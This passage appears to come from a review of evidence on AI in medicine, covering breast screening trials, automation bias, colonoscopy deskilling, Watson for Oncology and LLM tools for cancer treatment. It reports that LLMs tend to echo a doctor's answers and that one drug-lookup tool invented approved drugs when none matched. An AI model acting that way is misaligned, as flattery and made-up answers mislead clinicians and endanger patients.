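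The European expert panel is more optimistic. It sees a sign of real benefit in the full MASAI trial because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence against the idea that AI finds mainly DCIS. But a small invasive tumour can also grow so slowly that an older woman dies of something else first.

MASAI's other results leave the question open. The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but interval cancers differed by only 11. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so, apart from chance, the other 65 were probably a mixture of cancers that would have appeared later, at the next screening or afterwards, and cancers that would never have appeared. Finding the first kind early may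 have helped. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity, so a method can improve its sensitivity by overdiagnosing more women.

The next screening round could help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. If AI mostly found cancers early, there should be fewer left to find in the AI group next time. If the total number of cancers found stays higher in that group for many years, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, has called for studies of later rounds.

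The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* argues that AI can reduce over-detection. It cites Danish results in which false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent after AI was introduced. Fewer false positives spare women needless tests, but the detection rate also rose, from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, so the results don't show that overdiagnosis fell.

Screening is meant to prevent deaths, and there is no evidence yet on whether AI helps with that. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer. If 2 in 1,000 screened women died of breast cancer within ten years and AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, a trial would need about 740,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Interval cancers are a practical substitute, because they tend to be more aggressive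 than cancers found at screening, but fewer interval cancers would not guarantee fewer deaths.

### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether radiologists can stop reading low-risk scans, researchers would have to randomly assign women with such scans to have them read by one radiologist or none. One reader is a fair comparison because MASAI supports dropping the second reader. They would count the interval cancers in each group, record how advanced they were, and follow the women through at least one more screening round.

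In PRAIM, radiologists found between 1.3 and 2.3 cancers per 10,000 scans that the AI had classified as normal, so leaving those scans unread might add as many as about two interval cancers per 10,000 women. If the usual rate among low-risk women were 10 per 10,000, that would be an increase of about 20 percent. Ruling out an increase of that size would take roughly 390,000 low-risk women in each group, assuming that leaving the scans unread is as safe as reading them. That is more than seven times the size of each group in MASAI.

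Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, reports that a British trial now under way will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second reader. A radiologist will still read each scan. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that this arrangement works. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI with one radiologist found about 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found about 2 percent fewer, which was also non-inferior. However, ScreenTrustCAD was a paired study and has the same limitation as AITIC.

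A programme that wanted its radiologists to stop reading low-risk scans now would also face a regulatory obstacle. ScreenPoint Medical says that neither Transpara's CE mark in Europe nor its US clearance covers autonomous use.

A cut-off score that proved safe in a trial might not be safe everywhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software at 12 NHS sites, where it ran on 9,266 current cases without affecting anyone's care. The scores were distributed differently from those in the older scans, and the researchers had to reset the threshold. If scores shifted like this in a programme where radiologists did not read low-risk scans, some scans that needed a radiologist would go unread. Staff might not notice until interval cancers appeared months or years later, unless radiologists kept reading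 a random sample of the scans the AI had cleared.

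## Whether clinicians catch an AI's mistakes

Whether human review makes an AI system's output more accurate depends on three rates: how often the AI is wrong (e), what share of its errors the reviewer corrects (c), and what share of its right answers she wrongly overrides (w). After her review, the share of cases with a wrong answer is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The errors that remain after a clinician reviews an AI's answers are the AI errors she misses plus the errors she introduces by overriding correct answers. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them, or 5 percent, wrong. A reviewer who overrides 2 percent of the 950 correct answers adds 19 errors. If she corrects 80 percent of the AI's errors, she misses 10 and the total is 29. If she corrects only 20 percent, she misses 40 and the total is 59, which is worse than the 50 errors there would be without review.

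The next table keeps her rate of wrong overrides at 2 percent and changes the AI's error rate.

| AI's error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases, no review | Errors if she corrects 80% | Errors if she corrects 20% | Share she must correct to break even |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100 | 38 | 98 | 18% |
| 5% | 50 | 29 | 59 | 38% |
| 2% | 20 | 24 | 36 | 98% |
| 1% | 10 | 22 | 28 | Impossible |

Review reduces errors only if c, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, is greater than w(1 − e)/e, where w is the share of the AI's right answers that she wrongly overrides and e is the AI's error rate. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly override. If the AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases and she corrects 80 percent of its errors, her review reduces errors only if she overrides fewer than about one in 124 of its right answers.

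The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong in cancer care. At an error rate of 1 percent, the better reviewer prevents 8 errors and adds about 20. If the 8 are missed cancers and the 20 are unnecessary scans, most people would still want her review. The two rates rise together, since a more suspicious reviewer will correct more errors and override more right answers. Neither rate is fixed for a given person. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts the more often they saw them.

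To measure these rates, researchers need to know which pieces of advice are wrong. The simplest way is to plant the errors themselves.

### Wrong advice on images

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (very likely cancer). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

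| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Errors in 40 mammograms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

The last column applies the formula to the published averages. The supposed AI made 12 errors in those 40 mammograms, and only the very experienced radiologists made fewer, by half an error on average. They corrected almost half of the AI's errors but gave the wrong rating in about 18 percent of the cases where it was right.

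Those wrong ratings are less serious than they look. A radiologist who chose 1 when the answer was 2 counted as wrong, although both ratings mean nothing looks malignant. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents (doctors in specialist training), avoids this problem by grouping ratings that lead to similar care. It also counts automation bias only when a resident's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion, to distinguish following bad advice from making an unrelated mistake.

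The experiment has other limits. It mainly compares how radiologists did on mammograms with right advice and on different mammograms with wrong advice. If the 12 with wrong advice were also harder to read, the radiologists would have done worse on them even without AI. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that its 30 percent error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, but they might also be less careful with an AI that is wrong once in 50 cases, because they would have less reason to doubt it. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so at work.

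A smaller eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review did compare the same people with and without AI. Ten NHS breast-screening readers each examined 60 cases both ways, with a gap between readings. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with its prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time with the prompts.

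The readers searched less thoroughly when the AI marked nothing, even though they had not accepted a false statement. If the same thing happened in a screening programme, radiologists who saw the AI's output would catch 39 of every 100 cancers it missed, compared with 71 for radiologists who did not see it. The researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the result gives some reason to worry about the "normal" tag in PRAIM, which radiologists saw before they read the scan.

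False alarms seem to mislead inexperienced readers most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a normal vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60 to 47 percent, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63 percent. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a rating.

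People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Doctors who consulted a senior colleague instead of the software would therefore still risk being misled, although the colleague might make fewer or different mistakes.

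### Explanations and training

A doctor who can see why an AI reached its conclusion might recognise a bad reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea in a 2023 *JAMA* study. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states nine written cases each and asked whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) says the participants saw six AI predictions. According to MDedge, 226 received explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

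The researchers deliberately biased a model that made some of the predictions. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that, compared with working alone, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the standard model and its explanations, and 11.3 points less accurate with the biased model. The explanations did not prevent this drop in accuracy, even though they showed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant information. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives low bone density in patients over 80 as an example of such information.

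The two effects could easily hide each other in a hospital's overall figures. Suppose a model works normally for 90 percent of patients and is biased for the other 10 percent, who are all over 80. If clinicians responded as they did in the study, average accuracy would rise by about 2.8 points even though accuracy for the patients over 80 fell by 11.3 points. A hospital would have to measure accuracy separately for each group to notice the drop.

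Explanations add little to clinicians' accuracy, even when the AI is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when the software also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance. One reason may be that, as Sánchez explains, such highlights are approximations calculated afterwards, not a record of how the model reached its answer. Sánchez adds that a small change to the image can alter them, and that different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

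RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* lists three ways Dratsch has suggested to reduce automation bias: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence on teaching users is discouraging. In a randomised trial in Sánchez's review, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases with optional advice from an LLM. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

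### Good advice that radiologists underuse

Automation bias leads reviewers to correct fewer of an AI's errors, while the opposite failing, automation neglect, leads them to override more of its right answers. In the most detailed study of automation neglect, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past chest X-ray cases. They saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

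The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet access to its predictions did not improve their average performance, though access to the clinical history did. The radiologists adjusted their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but by less than they should have. Seeing the predictions improved their diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who were confident.

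Agarwal and colleagues attribute the diagnoses that the AI made worse to radiologists treating its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Radiologists also gave the AI's advice too little weight, but that can't explain the harm, because someone who underuses accurate advice should still gain a little from it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 percent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and raises her estimate to 40 percent. The AI also gives 40 percent, based on the same shadow. This adds no new evidence, so her estimate should stay at 40 percent. If she treats the two readings as independent, she will count the shadow twice. It raised the odds from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six, and applying that factor again brings them to 4:1. She would then put the probability at 80 percent, although the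 condition is still more likely to be absent than present.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist working alone or to the AI alone, depending on the AI's prediction. Few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, though many more would if radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own reading correctly.

This is the best experimental support for the role separation that Rajpurkar and Topol propose, though Rajpurkar also co-wrote the study. The case for delegation is calculated from experimental data, and the study did not test delegation in a hospital. The researchers also measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. If the panel missed something, an AI or a radiologist who noticed it would have scored lower.

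AI's effect also varied widely between radiologists. A later analysis of the group's data, described in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?*, found that AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. A hospital can't assume that a published average applies to its own staff.

### Language models and difficult diagnoses

A radiologist can check an AI's mark on an image in a few seconds by looking at the spot, but checking an LLM's diagnosis can take as much thought as making one. Sánchez hypothesizes that this difference may be why AI has helped clinicians more with detection than with open-ended reasoning.

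In a trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only conventional resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored little better even though GPT-4 working alone scored 92 percent.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by changing how doctors and the model work together. They wrote instructions that made GPT-4 compare its analysis with the doctor's, list the points of agreement and disagreement, and criticise each proposed diagnosis. One group of doctors saw the AI's analysis first, while the other wrote down their own answers before seeing it. The 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six of the cases Goh's team used.

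| | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using AI were clearly better than conventional resources. The trial did not show a clear difference between the two, or between either one and the AI alone, which scored 90 percent according to the paper's abstract and 87 percent according to its results section. So the redesigned system seems to have given doctors most of the benefit of the AI's knowledge, but there is no sign that the doctors added to it.

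The doctors may have added something that written cases can't measure, because the cases supplied the history, examination findings and test results that doctors normally have to collect themselves. The trial also provides little evidence about whether doctors catch errors. The researchers did not plant any, and doctors could usually score well by deferring to a model that scored close to 90 percent. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Those 12, about 8 percent of the total, are the most relevant to safety, but the published results don't show whether the doctors had followed bad advice or misunderstood good advice.

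Nearly all the participants said the tool's recommendations made them more confident, but confidence is a poor sign of careful review. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

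The best data from real patients come from the 16 Kenyan clinics that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe. Clinicians there caught 48 of 115 harmful LLM recommendations, or 42 percent, assuming they rejected every one that did not reach the final record. The 115 came from 1,469 visits, an error rate of 7.8 percent. By the formula, the clinicians' review reduced errors if they wrongly overrode fewer than about 3.5 percent of the other recommendations, but nobody reported that rate. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious harm attributed to the system, so the harmful recommendations that clinicians missed may often have had little effect on patients. Errors are also less dangerous in primary care than in oncology, where a harmful recommendation may concern chemotherapy or surgery.

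### Ways to make review more effective

The clinicians in these experiments were free to disagree with the AI, so giving reviewers authority is not enough, though it is one of the four conditions for effective oversight. Changing when and how clinicians see the AI's output may help more.

#### Judging first

A radiologist who records her own judgement before she sees the AI's output can't take a lack of AI marks as a reason to skip the search. The eye-tracking study suggests that this could help a great deal when the AI misses a cancer, since the readers, working alone, found 71 percent of the cancers the AI missed. But she also has to be willing to act on her own finding when the AI disagrees.

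In a study by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. This doesn't contradict the eye-tracking result. People who have written down an answer may be reluctant to give it up, which protects them from bad advice but also makes them resist good advice. When the AI is usually right, this reluctance does more harm. A trial that planted errors in the AI's advice to both groups would show how much this reluctance protects doctors, and a hospital could then weigh that benefit against the good advice doctors reject.

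#### Showing disagreements

If the doctor and the AI both judge every case, software can show her the ones where they differ. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, she is wrong in 100, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be wrong in about 5 cases. In about 140 others, only one of them will be wrong, and the software can show her all of these. She still has to judge all 1,000 cases first, but she can then focus on the 140.

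This works only if the AI's answer is independent of the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48 percent of the time when the system received the doctor's answers with the case, but 3 percent of the time when the AI went first. LLMs tend to agree with their users, and telling the model to disregard the doctor's answers did not always work. If the AI repeats a doctor's mistake, she loses the disagreement that would have alerted her to it. Developers can avoid this by having the model respond before it receives her answers, and hiding its response until she has finished.

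It's not clear how much the list of disagreements contributed to the better scores. Everett and colleagues point out that Goh's trial used the same cases without the special instructions and found almost no benefit. But 32 percent of Goh's participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent of Everett's, so experience may account for some of the difference. The system also failed to show the comparison in 10 percent of the cases in which doctors answered first.

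PRAIM's safety net applies both ideas to images, since it alerts radiologists only after they have judged a scan normal.

#### Withholding doubtful advice

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed worse when shown uncertain AI predictions, so it might be better to withhold those predictions. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which withholding some recommendations reduced automation bias.

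In the earlier example, an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a weak reviewer, who corrects 20 percent of its errors and overrides 2 percent of its right answers, raises the total to 59. Suppose the AI is unsure about 100 of those cases, which contain 30 of its errors. If the reviewer decides those 100 without the AI's advice, gets 20 wrong, and reviews the other 900 as before, the total falls to about 54. If she doesn't review the other 900, it falls to 40. In this example, a weak reviewer helps only in the doubtful cases, and she helps more there if she decides without the AI's advice.

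The result depends on how well the AI's uncertainty predicts its errors. If the 100 doubtful cases contained only 5 errors, the number expected in 100 random cases, withholding advice on them would raise the total from 59 to about 73. Image software usually produces a score that developers can test for this. LLMs are harder to test because they can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Everett and colleagues list reliable confidence estimates among the advances that future systems need.

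Uncertain AI predictions misled the radiologists in Agarwal's study, even though the radiologists could see the probabilities. Displaying the uncertainty, as Dratsch suggests, would be simpler than hiding the advice, but it may not prevent this.

#### Planting test errors

A hospital that plants errors to test a reviewer must remove them before they can affect a patient. Few of the AI's real errors are useful for such a test, because the hospital does not know about the ones everybody missed.

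The test needs to be fairly large. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. In the first example, where the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, review helps only if she catches more than 38 percent of its errors, so this result would not quite settle whether review is worthwhile. With about 90 planted errors, the margin would shrink to ten points either way. The hospital should also count how often she overrides the AI's correct answers, or it will reward reviewers who reject everything that looks unusual.

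Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by exposing them to mistakes more often, but the main reason to plant errors is to measure how well reviewers catch them.

### Four Polish colonoscopy centres

A reviewer who can catch errors today may be less able to do so after years of working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the live video. The usual measure of endoscopists' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

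Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

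| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent is unlikely to be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so they had already learned to work without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it.

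The study had no comparison group of centres that worked without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. This design doesn't support so firm a description as the one in a comment published with the study, which called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025).

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the doctors may have been busier. The researchers could not fully check either explanation, because the reason for the examination was missing for 37 percent of patients and they had no record of how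 long the doctors spent looking.

The detection rate with AI also suggests that the patients changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised the detection rate by about a fifth. With similar patients and the same benefit from the software, the rate with AI should have been about 34 percent. It was 25.3 percent, lower than before the centres had any AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Doctors who had lost skill only in working without AI should still have done well with it, whereas having patients with fewer adenomas would lower the rates both with and without AI.

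Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors who had become used to it did worse without it in the comparison group. A meta-analysis of 20 trials found a gain of 8.1 points. If the doctors in those trials had lost as much unaided skill as the Polish ones seemed to, only about 2 points of that gain would be real. This explanation is possible, but it assumes the effect that the Polish study was meant to establish.

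Other details make the finding harder to interpret. The fall was 15.1 points among the five women endoscopists and 2.9 among the 14 men, a difference nobody has explained. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which would happen if their early rates had been partly luck. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, with an average of 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 afterwards. The additional adenomas they missed may have been mostly small, so the effect on patients could be slight.

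### Replies and a three-year study

In a journal letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "deskilling" is the wrong word. When a tool reliably does part of a job, they say, people practise that part less and give more attention to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame for adenomas and more on making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They consider this shift harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend separately measuring performance with and without AI and scheduling regular periods of work with the AI switched off.

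The comparison with pilots is limited because a pilot usually gets a warning when the autopilot fails, while an endoscopist gets none when the software misses an adenoma. To notice that error, he needs the skill he has stopped practising. His review is also less of a safeguard if his attention has moved elsewhere.

In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov add that endoscopists move their eyes less when they use AI, which suggests that they wait for the AI's marks instead of searching. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry most about sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and which Budzyń and colleagues did not count. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agree that the effect could be larger for these lesions. They describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

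A later study, however, found no decline in detection without AI, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary published in October 2025. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years after it introduced AI, using more than 4,700 colonoscopies matched so that the patients were similar. Endoscopists who already found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients got better, both with AI and without it. The others neither improved nor declined.

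This study covered a much longer period than the three months in Poland, and its matching deals with some of the differences between patients. Its result also conflicts with one part of the Polish result, because the best-performing centres there declined the most. But the study took place at a single centre, and the research team included developers of the software. The commentary's claim that the decline in Poland was greatest among less experienced endoscopists is unreliable, because everyone in that study was experienced.

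The two studies don't settle the question for experienced doctors. The evidence of harm comes from three months of data with a large confounder, and the evidence of safety comes from one centre, so both are weak. The difference between the results may also be real, since doctors who search for themselves and use the AI's marks as feedback could learn from them, while doctors who wait for the marks could get worse.

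### Trainees

Trainees who always work with AI may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. None of the studies above measures this. The Polish endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience, and Okumura's study did not include beginners either. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors say evidence on less experienced endoscopists is scarce.

In Dratsch's study, inexperienced radiologists corrected only about a fifth of the AI's wrong suggestions, less than half the rate of the most experienced. If the senior radiologists learned to resist bad advice by working without AI, those who train with it from the start could stay at the lower rate. But the senior radiologists may also have been better for other reasons, such as having seen more cancers, and trainees can gain that experience with AI too. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend that trainees have regular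 sessions without AI and that their teachers test them without it. Both would be sensible even if the concern is exaggerated, because they would reveal any problem.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without. But skills gained or lost in the first period would carry over into the second. For trainees, a better trial would have one group learn with AI and another without, then test everyone with the AI off. Such a trial would need about 820 test colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Poland. It would need more if some trainees were much better than others.

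## AI advice on cancer treatment and the oncologist's check

Around 2014, IBM began selling hospitals Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. Staff entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (alternatives) and red (not recommended). The oncologist then made the decision, as with today's copilots.

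### Watson for Oncology

In 2017 the news outlet STAT found that Watson's cancer treatment advice came from a couple of dozen doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, although IBM's marketing suggested that Watson found treatments by sifting through huge amounts of data. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which carried the investigation, describes a training session on bladder cancer. Three oncologists had to tell five IBM engineers what Watson should recommend when the cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. They had to colour-code the options even though the surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients and the radiation oncologist pointed out that some of the choices weren't supported by any trial.

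Watson therefore learned which treatments these doctors preferred, not which patients lived longer. It searched the medical literature only to attach articles to recommendations already determined by how the doctors had trained it. Staff at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida did not seem to know this, and told patients they were getting a "worldwide consultation".

A year later, STAT obtained slides from internal IBM presentations. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), one document stated that one or two doctors (perhaps for each cancer) had trained the system on cases that engineers had made up. In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug's label warned against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial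 Sloan Kettering replied that such examples came from system tests, not advice about actual patients. It defended the invented cases by saying that old records reflect outdated standards of care. Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed.

Doctors could reject Watson's bad suggestions, but a good suggestion was little use if they had already thought of it. When Jupiter's oncologists consulted it about a 73-year-old with lung cancer, it recommended a chemotherapy they had already identified. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for its advice. Scientific American reported that hospitals with fewer specialists relied on it more. Those hospitals were presumably also less able to notice when it was wrong.

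### How a current tool answers a treatment question

Tools built on large language models can recommend treatments without doctors having to enter a preferred one for every situation. If an oncologist asks what to try next for a woman whose bowel cancer has spread to her liver, the tool would typically extract the relevant facts from her record, retrieve guidance that applies to her, draft a recommendation and attach references. Each step can introduce a different kind of error.

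When the tool extracts the facts, it may find no result for RAS, a gene test that helps determine whether drugs that target the protein EGFR could work for her. If it treats the missing result as negative, it may recommend a drug that can't help. Evidence on how well models extract facts for tumour boards is limited. In *Evaluation of ONCOTIMIA*, Lorenzo, Montaña-Méndez and colleagues (2026) found that the best of six LLMs correctly filled in 80 percent of the fields on a lung cancer form. But the researchers work for the company that developed ONCOTIMIA, and they tested it on ten invented patient histories.

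Tidier input seems to help a great deal. *PHENO-RAG* tested models on 489 real clinical notes about liver cancer. On the hardest task, about multidisciplinary discussion, the best model matched the reference answer exactly for 18.2 percent of free-text notes. This rose to 66.9 percent when the model received structured notes, worked examples and retrieved guidelines, though these figures don't show how much each change contributed.

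The tool then searches for guidance, but it may retrieve a passage about the wrong stage of cancer or from an outdated edition. Tools still usually do better with retrieval than without it. In *Enhancing pancreatic cancer staging with large language models*, a tool with retrieval determined the stage correctly in 70 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for a model given the same reference material without retrieval. The cases were fictional, complete and unambiguous, so the researchers regard the results as an upper limit.

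An AI tool can retrieve the right guidance and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing* describes a scenario with a 55-year-old man whose PSA was 2.8 ng/mL. The tool retrieved guidance that contained the answer, but it called his normal result "moderately elevated" and recommended an unnecessary repeat test.

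The draft may also rely on what the model learned in training, which may be out of date. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* tested AI models' advice on treating multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The models often left out talquetamab, a newly approved drug, and sometimes suggested drugs that were outdated or no longer on the market. Some recommended teclistamab and elranatamab after two or three earlier treatments, although US regulators had approved these drugs only for use after at least four. The models tested included o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced.

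An AI tool may cite a real article that doesn't support its claim. An oncologist who sees a reputable journal's name may not open the article.

| Step | Example of an error | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the facts | A missing gene test counts as negative | A program that checks for required results |
| Retrieve guidance | The passage comes from an old edition | A program that checks the edition |
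| Draft the advice | A normal PSA becomes "elevated" | The laboratory's normal range |
| Draft the advice | The patient has had too few earlier treatments for the drug | A list of approved uses |
| Cite sources | The article doesn't support the claim | A person who reads the article |
| Any step | The patient is too frail, but her record doesn't show it | A clinician who has seen her |

Ordinary software could catch several of these errors more reliably than a busy oncologist. The oncologist's check matters most when the relevant fact is not in the record or when the tool's advice addresses the wrong question.

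For routine decisions, a clinician's review may even make the AI's advice worse. The PSA tool followed the guidelines in more than 95 percent of scenarios, while junior clinicians did so in 60 to 75 percent. A junior clinician reviewing the tool's advice could therefore easily introduce more errors than they corrected.

### A tool that looks up approved drugs

Researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston built a tool for the narrower task of finding approved drugs that match a patient's cancer and its mutations. They connected GPT-4o to the Molecular Oncology Almanac, a database of such drugs that experts update monthly or quarterly. Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) report in *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations* that the tool was up to 95 percent accurate on queries the team wrote and 93 percent on queries from practising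 oncologists.

Dougherty reports in *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist's Assistant* that GPT-4o alone scored between 85.9 and 89.3 percent on the team's own prompts. Adding the database cut the error rate in the best results on those prompts from about 11 to 5 percent. The oncologists submitted only about 100 queries, so the tool's true accuracy on questions like theirs could be from about 86 to 97 percent.

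In one especially misleading type of error, the tool sometimes invented an approved drug when none matched. Eliezer Van Allen, who leads the laboratory, said this happened because LLMs "want to give you an answer". An oncologist who believed the answer might not look for a clinical trial. The team reduced this problem by making the model less creative, and it then reported finding nothing. A hospital could also have software check every suggested drug against the database, which would catch an invented approval without a doctor's help.

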